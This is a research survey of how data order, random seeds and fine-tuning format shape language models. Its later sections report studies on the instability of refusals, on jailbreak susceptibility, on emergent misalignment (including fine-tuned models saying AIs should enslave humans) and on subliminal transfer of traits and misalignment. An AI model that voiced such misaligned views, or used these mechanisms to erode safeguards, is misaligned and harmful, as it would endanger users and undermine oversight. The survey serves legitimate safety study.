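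The broad course of training also stays the same when the data order changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) separated the effect of data order from that of initial weights, which the PolyPythias comparison by van der Wal and colleagues did not do. It tracked which kinds of text contributed most and least to learning at each point in training. The main shifts came at similar stages in every ordinary run, with slightly more variation between data orders than between initial weights.

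However, reshuffling may affect how a model generalizes after fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) pretrained 100 models, one for each pairing of ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders, and fine-tuned them all in the same way. No order was reliably good. A seed's original score did not predict how well its data order worked with other initial weights (correlation 0.02), or how well its initial weights worked with other orders (−0.12). Results depended on the combination, although with only one pretraining run for each, some of this apparent interaction could be chance. But in another part of the study, with seven pretraining seeds and fourteen fine-tuning seeds for each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation in results.

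### Traces of order in shuffled pretraining

The order of training data had little effect on what the Pythia models memorized. *Pythia* (2023), which introduced these models, tested whether they memorized more of what they saw late in training. Passages that the models could reproduce word for word turned up at a nearly constant rate throughout the training data.

A more sensitive test found that Pythia and OLMo models gave slightly higher probability to passages from later in training. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of training passages whether or not the models could recite them. The correlation between a passage's position in training and its probability was only between 0.001 and 0.1, so position explained at most about 1% of the variation between passages. With up to a million passages,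 though, even a correlation this weak is clearly not due to chance.

The pattern was still detectable in most of the more than 40 fine-tuned versions that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested, and in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that had trained on another 544 billion tokens after the passages in question. The test also revealed an apparent mistake in the documentation of one popular Pythia model, whose activity matched the order of the original dataset rather than the deduplicated version listed in the documentation.

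The two findings are compatible because a shuffled order can leave a faint statistical trace across a huge number of passages without noticeably changing which ones a model can reproduce verbatim.

### Reading the time of training from activations

Training order leaves a much stronger trace when a model learns different things in separate stages. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up one, so that the model could not use what it already knew. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one group after another, with five passes through each.

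Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked the finished model about each made-up name, using a question that had not appeared in training, and recorded its activations. When they averaged each group's activations, the six averages lay roughly along a straight line, in the order the model had trained on the groups. This line pointed in nearly the same direction in four separate runs with different made-up names. The researchers suspect that the direction already existed in the pretrained model.

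A linear probe distinguished the first group from the last with over 90% accuracy. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the probe on some of the people and tested it on others, so it had not just memorized which name belonged to which group. Neighboring groups were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. The model could also learn to use this information. In a two-stage version, the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer which stage a name came from, and it was right for 79.8% of the names not used in that fine-tuning.

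They checked several simpler explanations:

- **Larger or differently spread activations.** They selected examples so that six statistics, including the size of the activations, had nearly the same distribution in both stages. At eight of the last ten token positions, this hurt the probe no more than randomly discarding the same amount of data.
- **Greater confidence about recent facts.** Balancing seven statistics of the model's output scores affected the same two positions, though more strongly.
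- **Differences in what the model goes on to write.** They generated 20 continuations from each position and balanced measures of confidence and variety. Accuracy fell by several percentage points at most positions but stayed well above chance.

The probe's accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, when it had not been fine-tuned, or when the researchers shuffled the probe's labels.

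It is less clear what the direction represents. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one group again, that group moved to the "most recent" end of the line, so the direction does not record when the model first saw something. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward that end. After 30 more passes through all six groups mixed together, the probe could still distinguish the first group from the last 63% of the time, although the model had by then seen both equally recently. The direction may therefore reflect a mixture of recency and how thoroughly the model learned something.

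The effect also appeared in Qwen models and in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, but always after fine-tuning in separate stages. Nobody has shown that a probe can identify when individual facts appeared during shuffled pretraining. Kuditipudi and colleagues' very small correlations suggest that this would be much harder.

### Learning to combine facts

Order can also affect what a model can do with a fact. *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" can answer "Japanese" when asked what language people in John Doe's city speak. The model has to connect the person to the city, then the city to the language. According to the paper, some parts of the model store the new fact, and other parts, which developed in pretraining, retrieve it and derive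 its implications.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite this work as evidence that training order can permit or block two-step reasoning. A plausible reason is that a model can practice drawing a conclusion from a fact only if it has already stored that fact. If it meets the conclusion first, it can memorize the conclusion as a separate fact. Two models could then contain the same facts and give the same answers to direct questions, but only one could combine new facts. Similarly, Allen-Zhu and Li found that shuffling biographies changed whether a model could use facts it had memorized.

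### Sorting from easy to hard

A curriculum is a deliberate order, usually from simple examples to difficult ones. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into fixed samples and changed only their order. One curriculum sorted the samples by the age at which people typically learn the words, another by how common the words are, and a third by the variety of verbs.

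On a test of English grammar, the differences were confined to a few phenomena:

- The word-frequency curriculum lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at least" and "at most" by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with a random order. It also lowered accuracy on two other phenomena by 3 to 4 points.
- The verb curriculum raised accuracy on one kind of question by about 9 points and on verbs of causing by 4 to 5 points. The gain on questions was largest in the smallest models and absent at 410 million parameters.
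- The age-of-learning curriculum had no consistent effect.

Elgaar and Amiri ran most conditions only once, and when a test covers many phenomena, a few large differences will appear by chance. The 14-point drop is an average over several model sizes, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

The effect may come from the source of the text rather than its difficulty. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code early in training and more ordinary web pages late. In a control run, reversing the verb curriculum removed much of its advantage in accuracy, so the direction mattered, but either difficulty or source could explain why.

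The smallest models went through the same broad phases of training whatever the order of the data, but the order changed how long they spent in each phase. In models with up to 160 million parameters, a random order also made the output layer rely increasingly on a few directions late in training, and the loss began to rise again. The curricula largely avoided the change in the output layer. These differences nearly disappeared at 410 million parameters and were small in a comparison at one billion. Order may therefore matter most for models that are too small for their data.

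A curriculum can also change which languages are easy for a model to predict. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained small networks on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order. When the training sentences came in random order, some languages were easier to predict than others. Presenting short sentences first generally changed the ranking of languages more than changing the random seed did. For one architecture tested on short sentences, the correlation between the random-order and short-first rankings was 0.04.

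The curriculum also made the networks worse at recognizing ungrammatical sentences. Transformers' accuracy at spotting a wrong type of verb fell from 81.0% with random order to 74.4% with the curriculum. The random-order results came from an earlier study, and the curriculum changed how often the networks saw sentences of each length, so order may not explain the whole difference.

### Reusing the same shuffle

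LeDoux's main experiment produced by far the largest effect. He trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set had 300,000 pairs of numbers, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Every network started from the same weights and was trained on every pair once per epoch, and only the order of the pairs differed.

| Order of examples | Accuracy on new pairs | Epochs |
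| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Shuffled once, then the same every epoch | 99.5% | 659 |
| Shuffled again every epoch | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer, same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

When the examples were reshuffled every epoch, the network memorized the training pairs but did not learn to add. It did not even memorize the pairs when the examples were sorted by answer, because each batch covered only a few neighboring answers and the next batch shifted the weights toward different answers.

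The order also influenced how the network solved the problem. Networks often do this kind of arithmetic by representing numbers as combinations of waves. In the network trained on the first order in the table, the main wave repeated 101 times over the range of numbers, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The spacing of 99 came from the sorting and did not appear in any individual example.

LeDoux chose conditions under which order was likely to matter. He ran the version with new shuffles from only one seed, but ran the two successful orders from six seeds each. One succeeded on five seeds and the other on all six. On an easier version of the task, with 26.5% of all pairs available, new shuffles worked too, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster. So order decided the outcome only when the examples provided too little information on their own.

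The effect also depended on repeating one sequence hundreds of times, so that the small changes it made to the model added up. Large language models see most of their pretraining data only once or a few times, which leaves little chance for such changes to accumulate. Still, because order can change a model without changing any example, someone who controlled the order could misuse it in ways that inspecting the data would miss.

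### Training in blocks

Fine-tuning on one type of task and then another is closer to what developers do. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, tested whether the order of the two types matters. They used a language model to turn neuroscience papers into eight types of exercise, such as definitions, multiple-choice questions and critiques of a study's methods. They then built a "transfer map" from hundreds of fine-tuning runs, which estimates how much training on each type helps or hurts performance on each of the others.

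The map was good at predicting which mixtures of exercises would work best, so Siboni and Rostami tried using it to predict the effect of order. They trained models on two types of exercise in separate blocks, using the same examples in both orders. They expected a third type to benefit when the type more helpful to it came last, and wrote down how large the benefit should be. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over three seeds.

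| Types trained in blocks | Type tested | Effect of putting the more helpful type last (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions, critiques | Two-step questions | +9.55 | 6.89 to 12.21 |
| One-answer multiple choice, causal explanations | Definitions | +2.08 | −0.87 to 5.03 |
| Two-step questions, multi-answer multiple choice | Causal explanations | −0.27 | −3.01 to 2.46 |
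| Two-step questions, one-answer multiple choice | Causal explanations | −0.66 | −1.74 to 0.42 |
| Definitions, multi-answer multiple choice | Causal explanations | −5.51 | −8.24 to −2.77 |

The prediction held for the first pair, where the map had predicted a gain of 8.32 points, and it held again for that pair in a smaller and a larger model. For the last pair, the effect was the opposite of the one predicted. The other three intervals include zero, but the experiment could not reliably detect effects below about two points, so these results don't rule out small ones. Siboni and Rostami conclude that the map does not, in general, predict the effect of order. The clearest null result came from a sixth pair, for which the map predicted almost no effect and the measured effect was 0.18 points, with a narrow interval around zero.

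The learning rate also affected the size of the effect. Siboni and Rostami normally lowered it gradually during training, which made the steps in the last block smaller. When they kept it constant, the effect for the first pair grew from 9.55 to 15.12 points. This fits the single-weight example, where larger steps gave the last batch more influence.

For the first pair, putting definitions last also scored 7.75 points higher than shuffling the two types together. Putting critiques last was therefore only about 1.8 points worse than shuffling. The shuffled mixture scored close to the worse of the two block orders, so shuffling doesn't always give a result halfway between them.

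Training on two datasets in two large blocks is the strongest way to vary their order, and Siboni and Rostami expect finer mixing to have smaller effects. Reshuffling a well-mixed dataset should therefore produce changes more like those between random seeds. But midtraining and post-training are large blocks, so changing the order of stages is closer to these experiments than to a reshuffle. Putting the most useful data last is not always best, since it lowered performance by more than five points in one of the five pairs.

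## Refusal in models trained by the same recipe

When developers test how well post-training has taught a model to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help, the result depends on the training recipe and on chance, both during training and when the model generates its answers. Developers usually test one finished model and attribute the result to its recipe.

### Different answers from the same model

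A language model computes a score z for every possible next token. Software then picks a token at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose an answer can begin with either "Sorry" or "Sure", with scores of 2 and 1. "Sorry" has a 73% chance at a temperature of 1 and a 97% chance at 0.3. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. At temperatures above 0, the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time.

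In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often this happens. He gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and collected 20 answers to each request from each model, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label. The table shows how often the label changed between the five answers at a single temperature.

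| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Random sampling can't explain the changes at temperature 0. Some probably come from rounding differences on GPUs, since Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 154 of the 876 requests. The judge caused others by labeling identical answers differently for 9 of those 154 requests.

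Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose label changed fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Labels also varied most on requests that are not clearly harmful or harmless. For Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label on 89% of copyright requests, but on none of the self-harm requests.

A single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common of its 20 labels 92.5% of the time, and the majority label from ten answers matched it 97.8% of the time. Giving a model's refusal rate for each request is therefore more accurate than saying that it does or doesn't refuse.

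### Fine-tuning with different seeds

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how much this effect depends on the random seed. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general instruction datasets from which they had removed safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. After each of five passes through the data, they gave the model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled as its harmfulness score.

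Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, five Llama models trained with the same recipe but different seeds scored between 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through one dataset.

The models generated these answers at a temperature of 0.7, so the range includes variation from sampling as well as from training. With 440 requests, sampling alone would give each score a standard deviation of at most about 0.02, and five models with the same true score would typically span no more than about 0.05. The fine-tuning seed therefore probably contributed to the range of 0.09, although this range is the most extreme of many cases and likely overstates the seed's usual effect. Scores also varied between seeds at temperature 0, where there is no random sampling.

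This variation can reverse a conclusion. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more harmful on average, but the ranges across seeds overlapped considerably. Fraser and colleagues point out that a researcher who had fine-tuned only one model might have reached a different conclusion.

### A twin study of language models

Those comparisons each started from a single pretrained model, so they can't show what a new pretraining run would change. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether two models pretrained separately on the same data, then given the same safety training, would fail to refuse the same jailbreaks (requests worded to get past a model's refusals).

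The starting models came from DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes, each a pretraining dataset with its own sources, filtering and mixture. For each data recipe, DataDecide provides three models with one billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The three have the same architecture and training objective, and differ only in their seed, which sets both the initial weights and the order of the data. An ordinary description of the training recipe would therefore be the same for all three.

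Chang and colleagues gave all 75 base models the same post-training. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, including refusals. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. They did this twice for each base model, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

Two models built on the same base model share everything they inherited from pretraining. If they resemble each other more than models from separate runs of the same data recipe do, the particular run must matter. The data matters too if models from the same recipe resemble each other more than models from different recipes do.

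Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 difficult requests, at a temperature of 1. The requests came from public benchmarks, and a safety-trained model should refuse all of them. WildGuard, a judge model, classified each response as a refusal or not. A model's refusal profile is the list of its refusal rates on each request.

### Correcting for sampling noise

The correlation between two models' refusal profiles shows whether they tend to refuse the same requests. It ignores differences in their overall refusal rates. If one model refuses every request 10 percentage points less often than another, their profiles still have a correlation of 1.

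Sampling noise lowers the correlation, so even two exact copies of a model would have a correlation below 1. If a model refuses a request half the time, its measured refusal rate over 20 answers has a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

To correct for this, Chang and colleagues split each model's answers into two sets of ten and calculated the correlation h between the two resulting profiles. A standard formula then estimates the reliability ρ of the full set of 20 answers:

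ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

For example, a correlation of 0.896 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.945. If r is the measured correlation between models a and b, the corrected correlation is

r / √(ρₐρ_b)

In the first 12 models tested, the measured correlation averaged 0.930 for twins and 0.767 for models from separate runs. Dividing these averages by a typical reliability of 0.945 gives about 0.98 and 0.81.

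The researchers post-trained the same 12 models again with the same seeds, changing only how the work was divided among GPUs. The repeats provide a check on this method because they should be nearly the same as the originals. The average corrected correlation between the originals and the repeats was 0.9999.

### What twins share

The table shows the average corrected correlations across all 25 data recipes. It includes two more sets of requests, one of harmful requests in plain wording and one of harmless requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

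| What the two models share | Difficult harmful requests | Plain harmful requests | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model (twins) | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.987 |
| Data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.890 | 0.867 |
| Neither data recipe nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 0.861 | 0.844 |

On the difficult requests, the correlation was 0.173 lower between models from separate runs of the same data recipe than between models that shared a base model. Changing the data recipe as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Twins had the highest average correlation in all 25 data recipes, and even the least similar twins matched more closely than any pair of models from separate runs.

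The correlation of 0.779 between models with different data recipes is still fairly high. Some requests are easy for almost any safety-trained model to refuse and others are hard for all of them, so any two models have somewhat similar refusal profiles.

Individual requests show a similar pattern. When one model failed to refuse a request at least 90% of the time, its twin also did so in 75.0% of cases. The figure was 60.9% for a model from another run of the same data recipe and 58.7% for one from a different data recipe. Some of the disagreement between twins comes from sampling, since a small change in 20 answers can move a rate across the 90% threshold. Complete reversals, where one model refused at least 90% of the time and the other at most 10%, occurred for about 2 in 1,000 requests in models from separate runs of the same data recipe, and almost never in twins.

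A model's refusal profile is distinctive enough to identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs, searched the other 75 models for the closest profile, and found the model's twin from the same run every time. With only 50 randomly chosen requests, they found the twin 98% of the time. A similar search for the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run was far less reliable, succeeding in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by chance.

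In the same analysis, about two-thirds of the noise in a single model's profile came from its pretraining run, a quarter from sampling only 20 answers, and the rest from the post-training seed. Asking the same model more questions can reduce only the sampling noise. The data recipe mattered more for how often a model refused overall than for which requests it refused.

### Does the seed explain the difference?

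The models from separate runs had different pretraining seeds, so the seed might have determined the refusal profile. To test this, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same initial weights and data order. The new runs differed from the original only in hardware, software versions and GPU rounding, and from each other only in rounding.

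Models from these runs had an average correlation of 0.844. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.985 for twins and 0.814 for runs with different seeds, so sharing a seed raised the correlation by less than a fifth of the difference between those two values. If the seed determined the profile, models from these runs should have matched almost as well as twins.

In a short test, the weights of runs with the same seed differed by about 0.00025% after one step and by about 2% after 100 steps. By the end of full training, the distance between the first rerun's weights and the original's was 94% of the distance between the weights of two runs with different seeds. Kwok and colleagues found the same butterfly effect in small image classifiers, and here it occurs in a language model with one billion parameters.

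Chang and colleagues also trained two models that each combined the initial weights from one run with the data order from another. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order had no detectable effect on the average correlation, which was 0.822 in both cases and 0.823 for models that shared neither.

However, this comparison involved only four base models. Models built on one of the two mixed runs had correlations of 0.843 and 0.851 with models from the two original runs, compared with 0.793 and 0.800 for the other mixed run. Individual runs differed so much that the experiment could easily have missed a small effect of initial weights or data order.

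The small advantage of sharing a full seed is also uncertain, because only one seed was repeated. On harmless requests, the runs with the same seed were less alike (0.819) than runs with different seeds (0.851).

The seed therefore poorly explains which requests a model refuses. Twins are alike because they start post-training from the same trained weights. Someone who trained a model from scratch with the same data, code and seed, but on ordinary GPU software, would probably get one that refuses a noticeably different set of requests.

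### The judge and other limits

WildGuard often misclassified refusals as compliance. In a sample of answers from the 150 models, it classified 55% as something other than a refusal, while people classified 30% that way. These errors could make twins look more similar than they are, because twins often write nearly identical answers and WildGuard may misclassify both in the same way.

To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each answer or how the judge had labeled it. Their labels gave an average correlation of 0.635 for twins and 0.479 for models from separate runs, a difference of 0.156 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). These correlations are lower than the earlier ones because they use only three answers per request and aren't corrected for noise. WildGuard's labels for the same answers gave a difference of 0.203,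 so using it as the judge may inflate the gap but probably doesn't create it. Labels from a second judge model also showed a gap, of 0.145 across all 25 data recipes.

The choice of safety data is a more important limit. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in supervised fine-tuning, about 13% of that stage's data, with the same number from other public datasets. Twins trained on the new examples were still more alike than models from separate runs, by 0.178. But models that shared a base model and had different safety data had a correlation of only 0.558, compared with 0.81 for separate runs with the same safety data.

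The safety data mattered more than the pretraining run, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. Most of the drop in correlation occurred on one collection of test requests, whose companion training examples were in the original safety data. The correlation was 0.390 on that collection and 0.821 on the rest. The new data also roughly halved the rate at which the models failed to refuse. So the finding that the pretraining run matters most applies only when post-training stays the same. The evidence for the effect of safety data is limited, because it comes from three base models with one data recipe and a single replacement dataset.

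All the models also belong to one family and have at most one billion parameters. The gap between twins and separate runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. These figures don't show what would happen in models hundreds of times larger, which may refuse harmful requests much more consistently.

### Differences that appear only after further training

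Two models can also have similar refusal rates at one stage and respond differently to the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of an OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters, which had already trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens from a different source:

- educational web text
- web text selected with another filter
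- discussions of values and how AI should behave
- safety text, containing harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them
- mathematical web text
- synthetic educational text

All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards, the copy that had finished on educational web text and the one that had finished on safety text scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability, so a developer would have had little reason to treat them differently. The safety copy refused slightly less often.

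Lu and colleagues then gave every copy the same DPO training on general preferences between answers. This training did not target refusal, but it reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy. They also replaced DPO with reinforcement learning that rewarded the two copies for correctly finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies learned the task about equally well, but refusals fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and by only 6.1 in the safety copy.

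The other sources gave little or no consistent protection, although synthetic educational text helped on some tests. The text about values and AI behavior contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text, so the safety copy had probably not just learned to repeat stock refusals.

The order of the training text also affected how much refusals fell during DPO, a clear case of path dependence. In another experiment, two copies of a model trained on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 20.9 points across three tests when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when it came first.

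Retaining more refusals did not necessarily make the model safer. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, and the two copies' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, according to a classifier. The three seeds for each copy varied only the stages after pretraining, so they don't show how much two runs of the same final stretch of pretraining would differ. A similar result in a Pythia model makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two Pythia copies started DPO with different refusal rates.

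The effect shrank when the model had trained on more data beforehand. The last column of the table shows how much less the safety copy's refusal rate fell during DPO than the web copy's, in percentage points.

| Earlier training tokens | Final stretch as a share of earlier training | Refusal protected (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 49 billion | 1.02% | 9.1 |
| 504 billion | 0.099% | 3.0 |
| 4 trillion | 0.0125% | About 0.5 |

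The middle result varied by 4.5 points between seeds, so it could be due to chance. But shortening the final stretch while keeping the earlier training at 49 billion tokens gave a similar pattern. A stretch of 50 million tokens still had a clear effect, while one of 5 million had almost none.

By this measure, 500 million tokens of safety text would make little difference at the end of a modern pretraining run. But midtraining stages are much larger. Olmo 3's used 100 billion tokens, about 1.7% of its longest pretraining run and a larger share than in any of these experiments. Lu and colleagues did not test a final stage close to that size, so it is unclear whether the choice of midtraining data has a comparable effect on how well refusals survive later training.

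## The form of fine-tuning data and emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment appears in a model's answers to harmless requests unrelated to the bad examples used in fine-tuning, whereas refusal tests use harmful requests. Several studies from 2026 suggest that the form of the fine-tuning examples matters as well as their bad content.

### The original experiment

Betley and colleagues reported the effect in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for simple code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model.

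In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans, one of the paper's authors, describes the test as eight open-ended questions. One asked for three thoughts about humans and AI, and the model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

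Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Fine-tuning on insecure code also had no such effect on these questions when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code and given a reason. The model trained on undisclosed flaws still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

Evans suggests that a well-behaved assistant is unlikely to produce undisclosed flaws and that a malicious one is more likely to, so each training step makes the model slightly more likely to behave maliciously in general. The model could fit the data equally well by being malicious only in coding tasks, but every example shows bad behavior, so none of them trains it to behave well elsewhere.

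### Questions that resemble the training data

Evans also reports that models gave more misaligned answers when the same questions were laid out like the coding tasks. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that this layout can reveal misalignment that plain questions miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, using at least three seeds for each mixture. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the models were instructed to fill in a code template and write the answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% for models trained on only 20% insecure code.

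Li, Dai and colleagues looked for a general rule behind such results in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They ran the training prompts and 822 test prompts through each model before fine-tuning, and measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and scored how harmful its answers were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, test prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73. That figure overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best.

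### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues then changed the format of the training examples while trying to keep the content the same. They turned bad medical advice into code, so that a question about who can donate blood became a request for a function, and the function gave the same wrong answer. They did the same with unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the insecure code as answers to people seeking advice. On average, the reformatted data produced 52.5% less misalignment than the original.

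The result is clearest for the two datasets converted into code. The paper is inconsistent about insecure code rewritten as advice. It reports that misalignment fell in every case, but also that the advice format produces more misalignment than the code format. The rewriting also changed some of the content. In one rewritten example, the assistant dismisses the proper fix as "unnecessary fussiness", a remark missing from the code version.

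Format also affected the models' internal activations. Earlier researchers had computed a "misalignment direction" by subtracting a fine-tuned model's average activations for aligned answers from its average activations for misaligned ones, and had found nearly the same direction after fine-tuning on different datasets. Li and colleagues compared directions across formats using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

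| Training data compared | Model | Content | Format | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical advice, aesthetic tastes | Qwen | Different | Same | 0.80 |
| Medical advice, financial advice | Olmo | Different | Same | 0.77 |
| Medical advice, the same advice as code | Qwen | Same | Different | 0.46 |
| Financial advice, insecure code | Olmo | Different | Different | 0.18 |
| Medical advice, insecure code | Olmo | Different | Different | −0.04 |
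| Medical advice, aesthetic tastes as code | Qwen | Different | Different | −0.12 |

Only the third row isolates the effect of format. Its similarity of 0.46 is well below the 0.80 for different content in the same format, so in this model format affected the direction more than content did. The values near or below zero come from pairs that differ in both format and content.

These differences affect whether deleting a direction from a model's activations reduces misalignment. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Deleting the direction found in that model cut the rate to 1.30%, but deleting the direction found in the insecure-code model instead raised it to 15.28%.

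The kind of request matters as well as the layout. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built datasets for four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) in each of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports). Misalignment spread more readily across subjects within the same task than across tasks within the same subject. The tasks differ in more than form, though, because an open request for advice leaves more room for a harmful answer than a request for a summary does.

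### Answer length and apparent recovery

Researchers had also reported that a small amount of good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky training, as if the safe data had protected it.

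But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again. They did not establish why length matters. One possible reason is that longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones.

The evidence that the immunity was an artifact is stronger than the evidence about the speed of recovery. According to the paper's summary, rapid recovery largely disappeared after the lengths were matched, but the caption of the recovery graph still describes the model as recovering quickly. There is little doubt that models can recover, because Askin and colleagues found that good data from almost any subject and task brought misalignment close to zero.

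Testing with plain questions can overestimate how far a model has recovered from emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and then on as many as 10,000 helpful conversations. The models could then pass the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when a prompt contained cues from the coding tasks.

### Learning-rate schedules

Some details of fine-tuning have no separate effect. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with five learning-rate schedules, which set how the size of training steps changes over time. Some lowered the rate smoothly, and others raised and lowered it in cycles.

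Misalignment generally rose as the loss on the training data fell, so a schedule that teaches the bad examples more thoroughly should also produce more misalignment. To test whether the schedule had any effect beyond this, Zhang and colleagues searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment. The gaps they found were small and shrank with more test data, as we would expect from noise. They tested only one model and one dataset, and all the schedules may have led to much the same solution.

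Given the link with training loss, part of the 52.5% fall in the format experiments could be because the model learns advice less thoroughly when it is written as code. This is difficult to check because code and prose are not equally predictable, so the same loss on both would not mean the model had learned both equally well.

Even good content can cause some misalignment. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry answers from an online forum, both the highest-voted and the lowest-voted answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted caused more. However, in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found almost no such misalignment in models fine-tuned on good answers to the same prompts as 12 of their misaligned datasets.

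### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass between models through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. They collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
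3. They fine-tune a "student" model on those answers.
4. They ask the student about the trait.

The student model often names owls as its favorite animal, even when researchers filter every reference to the trait out of its training data. Misalignment can spread in the same way.

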